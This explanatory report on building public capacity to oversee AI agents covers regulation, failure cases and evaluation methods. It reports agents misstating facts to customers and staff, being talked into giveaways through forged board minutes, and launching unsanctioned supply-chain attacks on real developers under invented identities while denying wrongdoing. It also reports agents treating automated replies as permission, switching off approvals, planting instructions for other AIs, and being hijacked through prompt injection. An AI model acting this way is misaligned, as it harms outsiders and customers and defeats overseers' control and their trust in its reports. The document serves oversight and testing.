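# Building public capacity to understand and oversee AI agents

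## What is an AI agent, and what does public oversight of one involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools, with limited human supervision. An agent can edit a file, send a payment or change a booking itself, whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves such actions to the user. Companies now sell agents that write and run code, operate a web browser or handle customer requests. Public oversight means that public institutions test, inspect and regulate these systems. This requires skilled technical staff, whom governments struggle to hire.

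Scholars in law, philosophy and computer science define agents differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, does not settle on one definition and instead selects products by four criteria. An agent must do most of a task without continuous input from its user. It must work from a broad instruction, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance. It must be able to change things outside the conversation, which requires write access to a computer. And it must handle vague instructions and new tasks. An airline's customer-service agent that handles only bookings might well fail the last criterion, but it raises most of the issues that matter to an overseer because it has write access. An agent can do harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website, while a chatbot often does harm only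 when a person acts on what it wrote.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the user keeps "goal autonomy", the choice of what to achieve, and the system gets "solution autonomy", the choice of how to achieve it.

### One agent, one booking

An airline customer might ask an AI agent to move booking 123 to 7 March. The agent is built around a model, here a language model, which on its own only produces text. Software called the scaffold, or harness, gives the model its instructions, memory and tools, carries out the actions that the model's text requests, and feeds the results back. The tools might be separate functions for looking up a booking, searching for flights and changing a reservation. Permissions limit what each tool can do, for example by allowing access only to this customer's bookings, or refunds only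 up to a certain sum. The transcript is the step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote and did.

According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, testing an "agent" means testing the model and its scaffold together. A model that does well in one scaffold may therefore not do well in another.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) follows an agent through a customer's request to change the date of a booking, with checks attached to each step. Under the policy in its example, a change within 24 hours is free and any other change costs $50. The agent first reads the booking (Los Angeles, 5 March, $200), and the check is whether the customer had already logged in. The agent then sends the customer these details and the $50 fee, and asks whether to proceed. Here the checks are whether the details match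 the record and whether the fee matches the policy. The agent may write the new date into the database only after the customer agrees. Finally, it confirms the change, and the confirmation must match the updated database.

An agent can say in its last message that it booked a flight when no reservation exists. For this reason, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from the outcome, which here is the final state of the reservation database. Testers who check only the outcome will catch a false claim like this but miss any bad steps the agent took to make a real booking.

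### A correct booking with a bad transcript

Cao and colleagues ran three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, in which software plays the customers of an airline and a shop. In one run, the customer wanted the cheapest economy seat to Philadelphia on the day after the original flight. The agent, running on Kimi-K2-Thinking, picked the right flights, made the right change in the database and received full marks. But the transcript shows that it told the customer the second leg departed at 5:00 PM, when the flight search had returned 23:00. The customer had also asked for the refund to go to a travel certificate. When the booking system rejected the certificate, the agent put the $2,580 on a gift card without asking.

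In another run, using GPT-5, a customer falsely claimed Gold status. The agent opened the customer's profile, which showed a regular member, but then wrote "Gold member" in its handoff note to human staff. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and had not changed the database, so this run also got full marks. A staff member who relied on the note could have paid the customer compensation they were not entitled to.

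Between 27 and 78 percent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one fault of this kind, with GPT-5 at the low end and Mistral-Large-3 at the high end. However, GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and upheld 94 to 95 percent of them, so few of those flags were false alarms, but this check could not show how many faults the judge missed. More importantly, any fault disqualifies a run, however small. A misquoted baggage rule counts as much as an unauthorised payment, so the range is not a rate of serious harm. Newer models may also do better. The results still show that a check on the final result can pass a run that an airline would not want to defend to its customer.

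Checks on results can also fail a run that some would call a success. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the airline policy of a related benchmark. The run failed the test as written. Anthropic considers the solution better for the user, but the airline might disagree. A score can't settle whose rules the agent was supposed to follow, so someone has to decide.

### Why an agent is an awkward thing to regulate

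Product regulation works best when a product stays the same after it is checked and its maker controls what it does, but AI agents meet neither condition.

An agent's risk depends on its tools and permissions. The same model is close to harmless in a flight-search service with read-only access, but considerably riskier with a payment tool and a file of stored card details. A regulator who knows only which model an agent uses therefore knows little about its risk.

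An agent also changes after release. Deployers add tools and rewrite instructions, the agent's memory builds up, and the developer may replace the underlying model. Reed and colleagues borrow the term "runtime behavioural drift" for shifts in an agent's behaviour as its interactions accumulate. An assessment of an agent may therefore be out of date within months.

Finally, several parties each control part of an agent. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it into use, as the airline does here. The model and scaffold often come from different developers, and another company may maintain the payment tool. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a few companies shape almost every one of these products.

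Knowledge is split along the same lines. In the account of Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations but not the uses to which others will put them, while the firm that uses the agent knows its own business and may be ignorant of failures that the developer has already seen. Commercial confidentiality keeps some of this information from travelling. Some risks appear only when components from different suppliers meet in use, so that nobody knew of them beforehand. (The legal vocabulary varies. Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for the intermediary that adapts a model and say "user" for the firm that puts it to work. In EU law the "provider" is roughly the developer, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system, as in the airline example.)

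### The AI Act and the fixed product

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most prominent attempt to model AI regulation on product safety rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act fits agents badly because it assumes that risk can be traced to a single technical artefact, assessed at a fixed point in time, and attributed to a predefined set of actors.

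Most of their evidence concerns what triggers duties under the EU AI Act. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and most software is classified by its intended use, which the provider states in advance. Providers also generally assess their own compliance before sale. The underlying models face extra duties if they have advanced capabilities, which the Act estimates from the computing power used in training. Giving an airline's agent a new payment tool does not by itself change either classification. The quality standards also fit agents poorly. Article 15 requires accuracy, which presupposes a right answer, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, equity and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct.

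The Act is less static than this suggests, as Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. A firm that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models calls for evaluations with tools and scaffolds attached, and for monitoring after release. Gardhouse and colleagues respond that Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reduce through design or technical information, while agents go wrong through the choices of deployers, who have the lightest duties.

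That answer is persuasive for deployers but has less force against the code of practice, which Gardhouse and colleagues themselves rate as comparatively comprehensive on performance failures. It also rests only on the text, because the high-risk duties do not start to apply until December 2027 and August 2028, and there is no enforcement record to check it against. California and New York attach duties to large developers instead of to particular products. This avoids the classification problem but leaves out smaller firms that build or deploy capable agents.

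### Two levels of oversight

Someone at the airline has to supervise the agent by setting its permissions, deciding which steps need a person's approval, reading transcripts, and stopping it when something goes wrong. This is the deployer's level of oversight. Above it, a public oversight body (an institution that tests, inspects, investigates or regulates AI systems, with or without legal powers) checks whether the supervision works. For example, it ought to find out whether the airline's staff would catch the false departure time, as they should.

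The AI Act includes a form of deployer-level oversight. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can follow what the system is doing, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and suspend it when certain risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles, because providers must specify oversight measures but nothing clearly obliges deployers to carry them out.

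They also doubt the measures. A stop mechanism is useful only if a person or a rule written in advance can recognise when to use it, and agents act faster than people can read. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once a payment has left the account. Close supervision also costs money and reduces the benefit of using an agent, so deployers have a motive to limit it.

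An oversight body therefore learns little by confirming that there is a stop button and a named supervisor. It needs to know whether the supervisor would notice a fault. It could test this by planting a known fault, such as a silent change of payment method, among ordinary transcripts and checking whether the airline's process detects it.

### The five tasks, and which of them need legal powers

A public body can learn only a limited amount about an agent's safety from published information. Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and they found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents. Oversight therefore depends heavily on what further information the body can obtain by agreement or compulsion.

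| Task | What the body does | Does it need legal powers? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Runs the agent on planned tasks and studies the transcripts | Not for a product on open sale. For unreleased systems, or a deployer's own set-up, it needs either powers or the company's consent |
| Inspection | Examines documents, records and supervision arrangements at the developer or deployer | Yes, unless the company agrees |
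| Incident investigation | Reconstructs what an agent did and why, after harm or a near miss | Not for public evidence and volunteered records. Yes to compel reports, transcripts and testimony |
| Rule-making | Writes guidance, standards or binding requirements | Only for binding requirements |
| Enforcement | Orders corrections, restricts or withdraws a product, imposes fines | Always |

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities, which already police product safety, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, have extensive powers on paper. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the national authorities can demand documentation and datasets, obtain source code under certain conditions, enter business premises, inspect without notice, and acquire samples of a product to reverse-engineer. The AI Office has similar investigative powers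 over providers of the most capable models. Enforcement ranges from warnings to fines and recalls, and can include asking third parties to cut off the interface customers use to reach a system.

The law on agents looks weakest on incident investigation. Providers must report a serious incident if a causal link to their system can be established. With an agent, the cause may be the model, a tool, the deployer's settings or some combination, and the evidence may be spread across several companies. Providers of high-risk systems must then investigate, but the Act does not specifically require them to report their findings.

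Much of the rule-making happens outside government. People drawn largely from industry write the technical standards under the AI Act, and the Commission can issue its own specifications only if that process fails. The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a company that follows it gains a presumption of compliance with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, and Meta is not among them. Both the standards and the code give developers wide discretion to decide what is "appropriate" or "state of the art", and an authority that wants to contest a developer's choice has to know what the alternatives were.

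Inspectors need skill as well as legal power. An inspector who obtained the source code of the agent that misstated the flight time would not find the false time there. The error is in the transcript, a few steps after the search result that contradicts it, and the inspector has to know to compare the two.

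## Where do agents fail when they are put to work?

A misquoted departure time is a small fault in a task the agent otherwise did well. Other documented failures are more serious, and they have four main causes. Some agents judge badly or give in to users who pressure them. Some commit scope violations, meaning they act outside their authority. Some follow instructions that outsiders have planted in text they read. Others fail because the people who run them set them up wrongly. One incident can have several causes, but distinguishing them helps because each leaves evidence in a different place.

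### The shop that gave away its stock

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told it to make a profit. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff, over the chat service Slack.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent that ran a shop and lost money. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them many discount codes and some free items. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it directed payments to an account that did not exist. After an employee questioned offering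 a 25 percent staff discount when almost every customer was staff, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic had given the agent control over prices, so a permissions check would not have flagged any of the loss-making sales. An overseer would have had to compare the agent's prices with its purchase costs, which is simple bookkeeping. They would also have had to read transcripts from different weeks side by side to notice that the agent announced a correction and then went on as before.

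A second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025). The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts this requirement among its most effective changes.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop still lost revenue in other ways. An overseer who tracked only discounts would have judged the change a success. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which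 is a risk for anyone who plans to supervise one agent with another.

Some of the errors took legal knowledge to spot. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a January delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A software engineer could easily have read that transcript and seen nothing wrong. The shop agent also offered a member of staff $10 an hour to act as security officer, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone.

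In November 2025 Anthropic lent the shop to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where nearly 70 journalists could use it. Joanna Stern's article on the trial, which To Vima republished, describes how one reporter talked the agent into a free-for-all over more than 140 messages. When another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

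Gardhouse and colleagues attribute this loss to the improved system from the second phase. In Stern's account, however, the loss came from the first version, which ran on the older Sonnet 3.7. The improved version arrived after a week, together with its chief executive agent, and for a while it refused to cut prices. Then a reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the minutes and made everything free again. They apparently didn't check the minutes against anything outside the chat, an omission that is harder to spot in the transcript than a wrong step would be.

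These customers were trying to break the system at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic has since replaced the models several times, and it told the Journal that the shop's model had fewer guardrails than the ones it sells. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent would give its stock away, but better evidence of why it happens. Anthropic suspects that training a model to be helpful leads it to make business decisions as an obliging friend would. Customers who stand to gain money will look for that weakness even if nobody asks them to.

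### Outside the agreed limits

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

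In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, where the code is public and strangers may propose changes. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. An outsider, whom SC Media names as Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, and the agent then tried to discredit him from another false account. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent also denied wrongdoing and swapped the code for a new malicious variant while claiming to have fixed an accident. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

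The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found the malicious proposal quickly and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that vigilant staff stopped them when no technical barrier would have reliably done so.

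A person reading the transcripts could have noticed an account under an invented name, messages to strangers, and an earlier post that the agent edited after someone objected. None of this affects the score, which records only whether the agent solved the challenge. The reader would also have to know the limits of the task, because writing to a software maintainer is normal for a coding agent.

The agent's written reasoning is harder to interpret. At one point the agent wrote that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was "genuinely real", but iTnews reports that it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI describes its evidence on this question as mixed.

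AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, so they may not have broken any rule. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in a simulation for AISI. A supply-chain attack targets software that the real victim relies on. Other language models simulated the network, tools and people, so the agent could not reach any real target. In most scenarios, it started partway through a hard challenge, after earlier attempts had failed. Its instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope, and internet access appeared to have been left open by accident.

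The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2 percent of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the same figure, along with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

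Souly and colleagues then examined more closely the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs of these scenarios. When they added one line to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in only 4 of 49.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs, while the two older models never asked. There was no operator, and the scaffold answered every question with a stock message telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44 percent of runs, sometimes after writing that the message was probably automated.

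An overseer can check for both weaknesses before harm occurs by reading what the deployer's instructions prohibit and finding out who answers when the agent asks for permission. A transcript may contain a clear request for approval that no person saw.

The 29 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity and the researchers designed the scenarios to elicit it. Astra may also have recognised signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result, which Souly and colleagues consider the main limitation of their study. But some runs used up their budget while the agent was stuck at an early stage, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

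In its safety overview of Astra, by contrast, OpenAI reports that its own tests found the model less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of the flagged cases, Astra scheduled an automation after turning off approval for individual actions.

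Both findings can be right, because a model can improve on average and still get worse in one kind of situation. AISI modelled its scenarios on recent incidents that combined a hard task with an open internet connection, which few everyday tasks do. OpenAI itself cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A public body with only the developer's figures would have seen the improvement and missed the attacks.

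### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. It has no fully reliable way to tell its user's instructions from text on a web page that it should only read. An attacker can therefore plant instructions where the agent will read them, such as in an email or a product review. This is called prompt injection, and when the planted text takes control of what the agent does, security specialists call it agent hijacking.

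An airline's booking agent might open a hotel's website for a customer and find an instruction to send the customer's details to a stranger. This customer has done nothing wrong, whereas the customers at the Journal were deceiving the agent themselves.

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with the company's cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. When CAISI combined them with agent hijacking, the attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

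That figure concerns one attack, by experts, on a product as it stood in mid-2025, and it comes from the company that sells the product. It does not measure how often agents in daily use encounter planted instructions or obey them. The episode is more useful as evidence of the skills such testing requires. A tester who knew only conventional security might have accepted the first verdict that the flaws were harmless. OpenAI credits the discovery to a team with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents.

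Agents can also plant such text themselves. In AISI's July runs, an agent left malicious instructions where, according to its reasoning, other AI systems might find and follow them. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. AISI had set up these runs to be independent, but the agents shared information between runs through a public website.

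To detect prompt injection, an investigator has to find the point in the transcript where the agent's actions stop following from the user's request, then look at what the agent read just before. The log must preserve what the agent read as well as what it did, because whoever planted an instruction on a web page can delete it afterwards.

### When the organisation makes the mistake

AISI acknowledges in its report that its own decisions contributed to the July incident. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, but this can't be the whole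 explanation, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

In the same month, Anthropic disclosed a related failure in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during the company's cybersecurity evaluations, Help Net Security reports. A misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet, whereas AISI had opened its connection on purpose.

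AISI has since begun to restrict internet access in its cyber ranges and add monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen. It published an update on its security changes in October 2026. Setup errors still occur. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, in a later test on a simulated company network, a misconfiguration gave OpenAI's models more initial access than the researchers had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short. Both models started from a position inside the network that a real attacker would first have to reach, so the results overstate what they could do from outside. AISI had kept internet access off during the test, and this time the error affected only the validity of the results.

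Someone has to look for mistakes of this kind before the first run, because they are already in place by the time an agent's odd behavior appears in a transcript. That means comparing the written plan with the actual settings to confirm that the network is closed where the plan says so, that the agent can complete the task by permitted means, and that an alert will reach a person who can stop the run. If a contractor hosts the system, the check has to include the contractor's settings. Someone also has to repeat the check whenever a more capable model is introduced, even if no setting has changed.

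### Why nobody can state a failure rate

All the failures described so far come from tests, simulations or trials that people set up to learn from. Testers keep transcripts, look for faults and sometimes publish what they find, but a company that uses an agent to answer its customers may do none of this. Agents have also harmed outside organisations. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, although the Hugging Face attack also began in an internal test.

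This selection makes the record overstate failures in some ways and understate them in others. Testers set very hard tasks, remove safeguards and invite people to misbehave, which produces more failures than ordinary work would. But a refund that goes to the wrong card in ordinary use may never be recorded, because the customer doesn't notice or the company just corrects it.

Much of what outsiders know also comes from the organisations involved. Anthropic wrote both reports on its shop, OpenAI described the test of its own product, and AISI investigated itself. AISI was fairly open. It published a technical report, said it planned to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the incident, and in October published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. But AISI declined reporters' interview requests and the government did not make its staff available, according to Scientific American's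 *AI agents went rogue again*.

A run of disclosures can reflect more searching as well as more failures. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a further case, found by its testing partner Irregular, on the day AISI reported its incident. AISI has also started auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. If the audit finds older cases, the count will rise even though agents have not become worse.

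There is also no agreed unit for counting incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that records the trials in the offices and the newsroom as a single incident, under the title *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025). AISI lists 19 actions in 10 runs and says they came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. A database could reasonably record the July events as 19 incidents, as 10 or as one.

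Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are less precise than they look because the runs influenced one another through the accounts and files that agents left behind, some runs had faulty prompts, and all of them involved the same kind of difficult task.

A meaningful failure rate requires a known number of tasks that resemble real use and a fixed rule for what counts as a failure. The figures for GPT-6 Astra vary widely with these choices. It attempted an attack in 29 percent of runs in AISI's scenarios, while the simulation that Socket cites produced about six serious flags per 10,000 tasks. An airline can't use either number to predict how often its own booking agent will fail. Someone would have to check a random sample of that agent's transcripts against the booking and payment records.

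## What must an evaluator be able to do to test an agent?

A public body that wants its own figures has to run an evaluation, which is a planned test of what an agent can do or tends to do. An evaluation has eight steps, and a mistake at any of them can produce a score that is precise but wrong.

| Step | Skill it needs | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| State the risk claim | Turning a worry into a statement that a test could contradict | A score that bears on no decision |
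| Build a realistic task | Knowledge of the field, and the engineering to imitate it | Blaming the agent for a broken test |
| Choose scaffold and budget | Experience of building agents | Measuring the limits of the set-up |
| Elicit | Finding out why a model stops short | Taking a poor set-up for a harmless model |
| Run repeatedly | Experimental design | Taking luck for ability |
| Read transcripts | Close reading by someone who knows the task | Missing cheating, or harm done on the way to a right answer |
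| Score | Writing grading rules and checking them against people's judgement | A number that hides a disputed choice |
| Report uncertainty | Statistics | Announcing a difference that the runs do not support |

### Stating the claim

An evaluator must be able to state a claim specific enough to test, such as "A customer who lies about their membership status can obtain a refund that the airline's policy forbids," rather than "The booking agent is unsafe." The evaluator then knows what the customer has to say, which records to check afterwards, and what result would count against the claim.

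Some claims about agents concern ability, such as whether an agent can take over a company's network, and others concern tendency, such as whether it stays within its limits when a task gets hard. If an agent succeeds at a task 60 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 percent. The chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. A security agency should look at the 99 percent, since an attacker can try again, while an airline that has to serve every customer correctly should look at the 8 percent.

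Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics saw a product well short of what a competent engineer would deliver. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) trace such disputes to claims that nobody had spelled out. The compiler was strong evidence that agents can work productively on a long, well-specified project, but weak evidence that the result was fit for use. In their own test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They defined success as publication of the app and also counted how often a person had to step in.

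### Building a task that works

In 2025 public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission tested agents together, mainly to learn how such tests go wrong. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The European Commission published *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* in July 2025, so the models are old by now, but evaluators can still learn from the faults in the tests.

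The fraud and leakage tests used simulated tools that took no real actions. The simulated GitHub search did not accept a search format that the real site accepts, and agents often used that format. Testers also disagreed about what some tasks meant. For example, they could not easily say whether an agent that sends personal data to a doctor without anonymising it has leaked that data.

The cybersecurity tests had plainer faults. In one task, the agent had to download a file, but the test machine could not find the website. Both models failed all ten attempts, although staff could open the file in an ordinary browser. In another task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt", but its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test machine in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's.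 An error message in a transcript may not be why the attempt failed, and a more capable model might have worked around the fault. The percentages are best read as the share of failures to check before blaming the model.

A broken tool can also make an agent look safe. In the joint exercise, the models resisted prompt injection better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed these runs also saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi. It suspects the models were worse at following Farsi instructions of any kind, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

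Faulty tasks can remain in a published benchmark for years. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, in which agents serve simulated airline customers. In nine tasks, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When the researchers removed these tasks, the average chance that an agent completes a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent across 13 models. Some of that rise was inevitable, because they began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. But they then checked the tasks by hand, and counting impossible tasks as failures does understate what agents can do.

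A tester can avoid some of these faults by using a real setting, as Kapoor and colleagues did. Their App Store test took about eight hours of staff time to set up, and two rehearsals exposed several defects before the main run. The researchers kept the agent on an isolated virtual machine, checked on it daily and left the final release of the app to a person. UK AISI learned in July that a realistic test with open internet access also needs containment.

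### Choosing the scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The scores differ because the model ran in different scaffolds, or harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

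The choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, far above its best score in the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, it did worse at "low" (17.5 percent) than at "none" (35.2 percent), so a tester can't assume that turning a setting up will help. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

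Both scores are valid for different purposes. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so it is suitable for comparing models. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer could get from the model. A public body that wants to know how much damage an agent could do should test it in the strongest scaffold that a user or attacker could plausibly assemble.

Comparing scores from the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely published comparison, which TNW also ran, of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, so its lead is still large, but smaller than the published comparison suggested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported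 in July that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled Sol's scores. OpenAI benefits from a high score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra confirm that such features matter.

### Setting the computing budget

Testers usually cap how much work an agent may do, often in tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. In the joint exercise, doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. A tester could reasonably have concluded that the smaller cap was enough.

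That conclusion was out of date for cybersecurity by March 2026. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a study in which UK AISI and the testing company Irregular each ran part of their private test sets with far larger budgets than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the typical size, while older models gained less. About 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

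Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling added five points (an invented figure), going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, or 4.3 doublings, would add about 22 points. That increase also costs up to 20 times as much. Still, the average run at 50 million tokens cost UK AISI about $10 and none cost more than $60, so the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

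UK AISI could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model, and it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. The study also did not establish whether the result holds outside cybersecurity. UK AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, partly answers that question. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25 percent, but on a healthcare benchmark every model levelled off within its usual budget. Extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has just written.

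The follow-up also shows how much a token cap can lower a model's score. UK AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For the best current models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a model's success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, its score is only a lower bound on its ability.

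Irregular proposes deciding where to stop raising the budget by tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This falls as a larger budget makes the first successes possible, then rises once extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a good guide to what an ordinary user would spend. It is less useful for judging a security threat, because a well-funded attacker may pay much more for one success. A low cap is still useful for comparing models over time. UK AISI keeps one at 2.5 million tokens for this purpose and acknowledges that it understates what the models can do.

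### Eliciting the agent's full ability

Elicitation means getting a system to show its full ability in a test. It involves the scaffold and the budget, but the rest is mostly finding out why a particular model stops short. In the joint exercise, one of the two models in the cybersecurity tests gave up in about 40 percent of its failed runs. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, that share fell to between 30 and 33 percent. The same model became less accurate when testers raised its temperature, a setting that controls randomness, while the other model's accuracy hardly changed. Seah and colleagues recommend trying such settings on a few tasks before the full test.

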